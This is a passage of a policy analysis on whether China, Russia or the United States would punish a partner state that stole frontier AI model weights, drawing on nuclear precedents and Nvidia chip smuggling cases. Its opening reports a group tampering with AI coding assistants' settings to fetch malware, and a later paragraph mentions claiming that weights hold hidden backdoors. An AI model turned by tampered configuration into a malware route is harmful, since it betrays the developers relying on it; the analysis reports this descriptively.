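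The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a different kind of abuse. A suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. It tampered with the settings of its victims' AI coding assistants to make them fetch malware, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026). The group exploited programmers' trust in these assistants and did not need to own a powerful model.

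Google also found a system set up to look for software flaws and attack them without human direction, the first such system it had identified. Google did not link the system to North Korea or confirm that anyone had used it that way.

There is no publicly confirmed case of North Korea stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). Its known uses of AI have relied on published models and tools, commercial accounts and other people's software. A theft could have gone unnoticed, or the victim could have kept it quiet, so the lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. North Korea has skilled hackers and a reason to want better models than it can download.

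## Would a great power stop a partner that stole AI?

There is no public case of a great power deciding how to respond to a client that stole a frontier AI model. One view is that the patron would overlook the theft, as Washington overlooked Pakistan's bomb, because confronting a useful partner would harm its interests more. The opposing view is that even rivals would cooperate to keep powerful AI out of uncontrolled hands, because it would endanger everyone.

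### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patron acts against a client's proliferation when it threatens the patron's own interests.
2. A client's theft of AI will often hurt the patron's rival more than the patron.
3. Acting would cost the patron influence over the client.
4. The patron will therefore deny the theft, delay, or act only where it costs little.

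The nuclear record supports the claim about interests, but other governments can change a patron's interests. An Iranian bomb threatened Israel and American forces far more than it threatened China. Yet China cancelled the uranium plant near Isfahan at a time when it wanted American reactors and a successful summit. A pessimist therefore has to argue both that China would not act unprompted and that nobody will offer it enough to act. The second claim is harder to be sure of, because China wants advanced chips and Washington controls much of the supply.

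It is also hard to predict who a stolen digital weapon will harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in China and Russia. Its makers had used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the US and British governments later blamed North Korea. If they were right, North Korea harmed its own patrons, China and Russia, with a stolen American tool.

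But neither patron is publicly known to have punished North Korea for WannaCry. China enforced sanctions strictly that autumn, but in response to missile and nuclear tests. Before any government had formally blamed North Korea, Vladimir Putin named US intelligence as the source of the worm. A patron could respond similarly to an AI theft, by blaming the laboratory for letting its model be stolen. The premise that a rival will suffer most is weakest for biological weapons, because a pathogen that a client designed with a stolen model could kill people in the patron's own cities.

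The claim about lost influence is doubtful because a patron can act without risking much. China could expel North Korean hackers, close front companies on its soil or act against their bankers, all without touching the oil pipeline. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US Treasury finding that Chinese companies and individuals had helped finance North Korean and Iranian weapons programmes. But China had similar low-risk options against North Korea's purchases of missile parts and made little use of them. This weakens the pessimist's explanation more than the forecast, because China may not care enough to act even when it would risk little by doing so.

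Finally, selective action might be enough. American pressure on suppliers slowed Pakistan's nuclear programme even while Washington protected Pakistan's aid. But a partner could use a stolen model much sooner than Pakistan could build a bomb, so a slow or partial response would achieve less.

### The common-interest argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, make the case for cooperation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that all nations have an interest in keeping AI chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the United States also helped Russia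 secure dangerous material through the Nunn–Lugar programme. They think the United States could similarly urge China to safeguard its AI chips.

They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced chips, much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would protect their weights and research ideas from theft. Developers would also build safeguards into their models and check the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities. Governments could also agree to ban publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

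The argument resembles Coe and Vaynman's account of why Moscow and Washington both opposed new nuclear powers, even among their friends. Hendrycks and his co-authors add a reason specific to AI. They expect great powers to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This deterrence would be less stable if an unpredictable regime also had large numbers of chips, so each great power would have a selfish reason to limit how many states have them.

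The phrase "small pariah states" is the weakest part of the argument. North Korea is a pariah to the United States, but it is China's treaty ally and supplies Russia with artillery shells. Great powers can agree about terrorists fairly easily because none of them needs al-Qaeda as a partner. Grouping North Korea with terrorists leaves out the great-power support that has protected it.

Nunn–Lugar is also a better precedent for protecting laboratories than for restraining client states. Russia accepted American money to secure its own material, and neither government had to confront a partner. China might well accept help, or at least advice, on guarding its own chips and models, but that wouldn't show that it would punish North Korea for stealing from an American company.

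The comparison between chips and uranium is less useful once someone has stolen a model. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to create a model and its test performance. But a thief gets a model that is already trained, so chip controls would do more to stop a client from training its own model than to stop it from using a stolen one.

The paper's proposals on theft and on deterrence are also in tension. The paper includes stealing weights among the covert actions that great powers might take against each other's AI projects. It also describes securing laboratories against a superpower as implausible, and aims instead to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. A government that steals weights itself will find it awkward to condemn a client for doing so. The client may also be able to steal the weights from that government.

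The common-interest argument is therefore strongest for actors that no great power needs and for harms that would spread to everyone, such as a pandemic. It is much weaker for a client state that mostly uses stolen AI to spy on South Korea or steal cryptocurrency.

### What governments have said and agreed

China and the United States have started to cooperate on AI risks. In mid-September 2026, Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) reported that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing. A proposal followed days later for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system at the White House that month. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership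 (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The theft of a model would plausibly be worth reporting through the alert system. The United States could then show China its evidence in private, but China could acknowledge the warning and still do nothing about the thief.

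China has been much less cooperative when the United States accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. In September, US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese firms of using distillation to imitate American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use. It accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and threatened countermeasures, but repeated its offer of talks (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

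Distillation is different from stealing weights, and the commerce ministry was not defending hacking. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. The agreement covered only the two governments' own conduct, so it did not commit China to stop North Korean hackers.

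Russia led the campaign for the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. States that join must make it a crime to break into computer systems, which would cover most thefts of weights. But governments wrote the convention mainly to deal with criminals, and Russia seems unlikely to use it against a state that supplies its army. Russia's veto of the UN panel on North Korea is probably a better guide to how it would respond.

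Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group that includes China, Russia and the United States. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
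- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

The published proposal does not cover stealing or transferring models, or what a government should do about a partner that does either. Its phrase about bad actors comes closest, but China and Russia would have to agree on who the bad actors are. A duty to report stolen weights would be easier to add, because the proposal already asks developers to report incidents.

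### Nvidia chips and South-East Asia

The best recent evidence of how Washington treats its partners' conduct on AI comes from the smuggling of chips to China in breach of US export controls. Several smuggling routes run through Malaysia and Singapore. Both countries depend on the United States less than Pakistan did in the 1980s, but they would struggle to replace American AI chips.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks the gap fits smuggling. The gap doesn't prove it, since customs services can classify the same shipment differently or disagree about where it came from. But if the servers were smuggled, China's customs service recorded them on arrival. Beijing had no wish to stop them, because it objects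 to the American export controls.

In December 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The customers allegedly included Megaspeed, a cloud-computing firm in Singapore, and some with ties to the Chinese military, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) notes that prosecutors had first charged two of the men in March. The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* describes an alleged trick of showing US inspectors fake servers after the real ones had gone to China. No court has yet ruled on these charges.

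Washington's partners acted partly because Washington pressed them. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries were expanding their investigations and that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers.

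The United States then imposed a much broader restriction. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempted companies with American headquarters if exporters report the sales. It also required a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), so this was more than a low-level technical decision.

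The new rule quickly affected business. A week after it took effect, The National reported that Nvidia had halted chip shipments to South-East Asia (*Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, 2026). Even before the rule was published, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

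This was a firmer response than Pakistan received in the 1980s, and American interests help explain the difference. The smuggled chips were going to America's main rival, and Washington did not need Malaysia for a war. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US government also expected close scrutiny from Congress. Even so, Washington acted well after the first suspicious trade figures, and it punished traders and restricted exports without directly penalising a partner's government.

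American export rules are less developed for models than for chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Washington never enforced it, and formally withdrew it in the same November document that tightened chip controls. If a partner passed on stolen weights, US prosecutors could still use laws on hacking and trade secrets.

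### Four scenarios

These forecasts rest on few cases, so "high" confidence means only that the opposite result would be surprising. They cover only the patron's response, not what the victim might do itself.

| Scenario | Likely response | Confidence | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea steals a model from a US laboratory | China questions the evidence and at most closes a few accounts or front companies. Russia does nothing. | High | Either patron publicly imposes a penalty over the theft and keeps it in place for six months |
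| North Korea steals a model from a Chinese laboratory | China acts quickly and privately against North Koreans on its soil, but keeps supplying oil | Moderate | The people and companies involved are still operating in China six months after Beijing learns of the theft, or China cuts off oil |
| A US partner diverts controlled chips or models | The United States prosecutes traders and restricts exports, but avoids penalising the partner's government | High for chips going to China, low for models | Washington directly penalises the government, or drops its restrictions while it knows diversion continues |
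| A client resells what it stole | The patron pursues the middlemen, and punishes the client only if the buyer threatens the patron | Low | The patron punishes the client over a buyer that poses it no threat, or ignores a sale to one that does |

**North Korea steals from a US laboratory.** The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a partial precedent. Washington blamed North Korea and asked China to help block North Korean cyberattacks. China condemned cyberattacks in general but took no visible action against Pyongyang. The theft of a valuable AI model would be more serious, but it would also give China a reason to ask North Korea for a copy. Russia would be similarly tempted, and it needs North Korea's weapons while the war in Ukraine continues.

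China might do more if the United States offered something valuable in return, or if North Korea used the model against Chinese targets. A private warning from China would not disprove the forecast, and outsiders might never hear about it.

**If North Korea stole AI from a Chinese laboratory**, China would be the victim as well as the patron. It could expel the hackers, restrict North Korea's internet connections and search the companies that helped them, without waiting for American evidence. China's behaviour in 2017 suggests that there are limits to what it will tolerate from North Korea, although American threats also influenced China that year.

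China would still fear a collapse in North Korea, so a long oil cutoff is unlikely. China would probably also hide the theft to avoid embarrassment, which would make this forecast hard to check, since a secret response can look like no response. China's losses would depend on which model North Korea took. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so North Korea would probably steal an unreleased or military one, which Beijing would be more anxious to protect.

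**A US partner diverts chips or models.** The recent cases support this forecast for chips going to China, but they do not show what Washington would do if it urgently needed the partner. In a war over Taiwan, for example, it might overlook smuggling by a country that let American forces use its bases. The forecast is also less certain for models, because there is no comparable record of partners diverting them.

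An early test will come in February 2027. Under the November rule, data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to American chips. If many miss the deadline and keep receiving chips, Washington tolerates more than its rules allow.

**A client resells what it stole.** North Korea probably supplied the uranium gas that reached Libya, and it helped Syria build a reactor. China is not known to have punished North Korea for either. The United States eventually helped break up A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network but did not punish Pakistan. Both patrons put their relationship with the client ahead of punishing it for spreading nuclear technology.

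A great power might be more willing to stop a partner from selling stolen AI to terrorists. Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, so Russia would have good reason to act if North Korea sold the group a dangerous model. China also fears militant groups. But even a patron that acted immediately could be too late to stop further copies. Confidence is low because no nuclear case involved a finished product that the seller could copy.

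### Which remedies would help?

A law can make a threat more believable by setting the penalty before anyone knows which partner will break the rules. The Pressler amendment eventually forced an end to aid that two presidents had continued. But American officials avoided finding China guilty over either the M-11 missiles or the ring magnets when such a finding would have triggered severe sanctions.

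A penalty for AI theft would work better if it were small enough for a president to accept and an independent body decided whether the theft had happened. A three-month pause in new chip licences might be suitable for a US partner. Under the vaguer November rule, "countries that tolerate evasion" could face consequences, including import restrictions, but Washington is not committed to imposing any of them and so has room to excuse a partner it needs.

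Fixed American penalties would have much less effect on a Chinese client. North Korea buys almost nothing from the United States, so Washington would have to penalise Chinese companies or the Chinese state to put pressure on it. That would risk a far more damaging dispute with China.

**Waivers that expire** force a government to decide again whether tolerance is worth it. But Congress let the Symington waiver for Pakistan lapse in 1987 and then renewed it. Similarly, in November 2025, under a trade truce with China, Washington suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to companies owned by those on its restricted lists. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

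An expiry date is therefore not much use if officials can postpone it. A better waiver would end unless the government published new evidence that the partner had improved and Congress voted to renew the waiver. It should also last months rather than years. The six-year waiver that Reagan requested for Pakistan would be far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Evidence works best when a patron can act on it without public humiliation but cannot ignore it indefinitely. Before Musharraf moved against Khan, American officials privately showed him detailed evidence, and Powell then warned him that it would soon become public. By contrast, China quickly rejected the public accusations about distillation. The two situations differ in other ways, especially since Musharraf needed American support, but sharing evidence privately before publishing it seems worth trying again.

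The new alert system between China and the United States could carry that evidence. Investigators might show China the server addresses and accounts that North Korean hackers had used, giving it specific targets to shut down. They would have to be careful about how much they revealed, because China could pass the details to North Korea and help it avoid detection next time.

Duties on chip sellers and data centres are one of the more promising remedies, because governments can police companies more easily than they can police useful partners. The November rule requires these companies to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls those customers. That could expose some of the front companies through which a partner might rent computing power. But the rule concerns large volumes, and a partner could run a stolen model on a few servers.

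Companies also have a commercial reason not to look too closely. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials found gaps in the company's checks on smuggling. Paperwork and a quick visit may not expose fake servers, which smugglers have allegedly used. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest chips that report their approximate location and need regular electronic permission to keep working, which are checks a fake server could not answer. They accept that these measures would be imperfect, and older chips without them would remain in use for years.

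Preventing the theft is the most reliable remedy because it does not require a patron's help. A laboratory can limit which employees can access its weights, watch for unusually large data transfers and prepare for a dishonest insider. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief cannot safely rely on the weights.

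According to the paper, these measures are unlikely to stop a superpower. North Korea falls somewhere between a superpower and the terrorist groups the paper discusses, and it has already stolen enormous sums from well-funded companies. Better security would probably still prevent some thefts and give defenders more time to notice others.

Governments can recover some of North Korea's other stolen property without China's consent. *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Justice Department obtained a court's permission to seize more than $1.2 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A court could also order an American cloud company to stop running a stolen model, but it could not recover a copy on a server in Pyongyang. Defenders could then only limit the damage, by fixing software flaws the model might find and preventing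 the thief from getting more chips.
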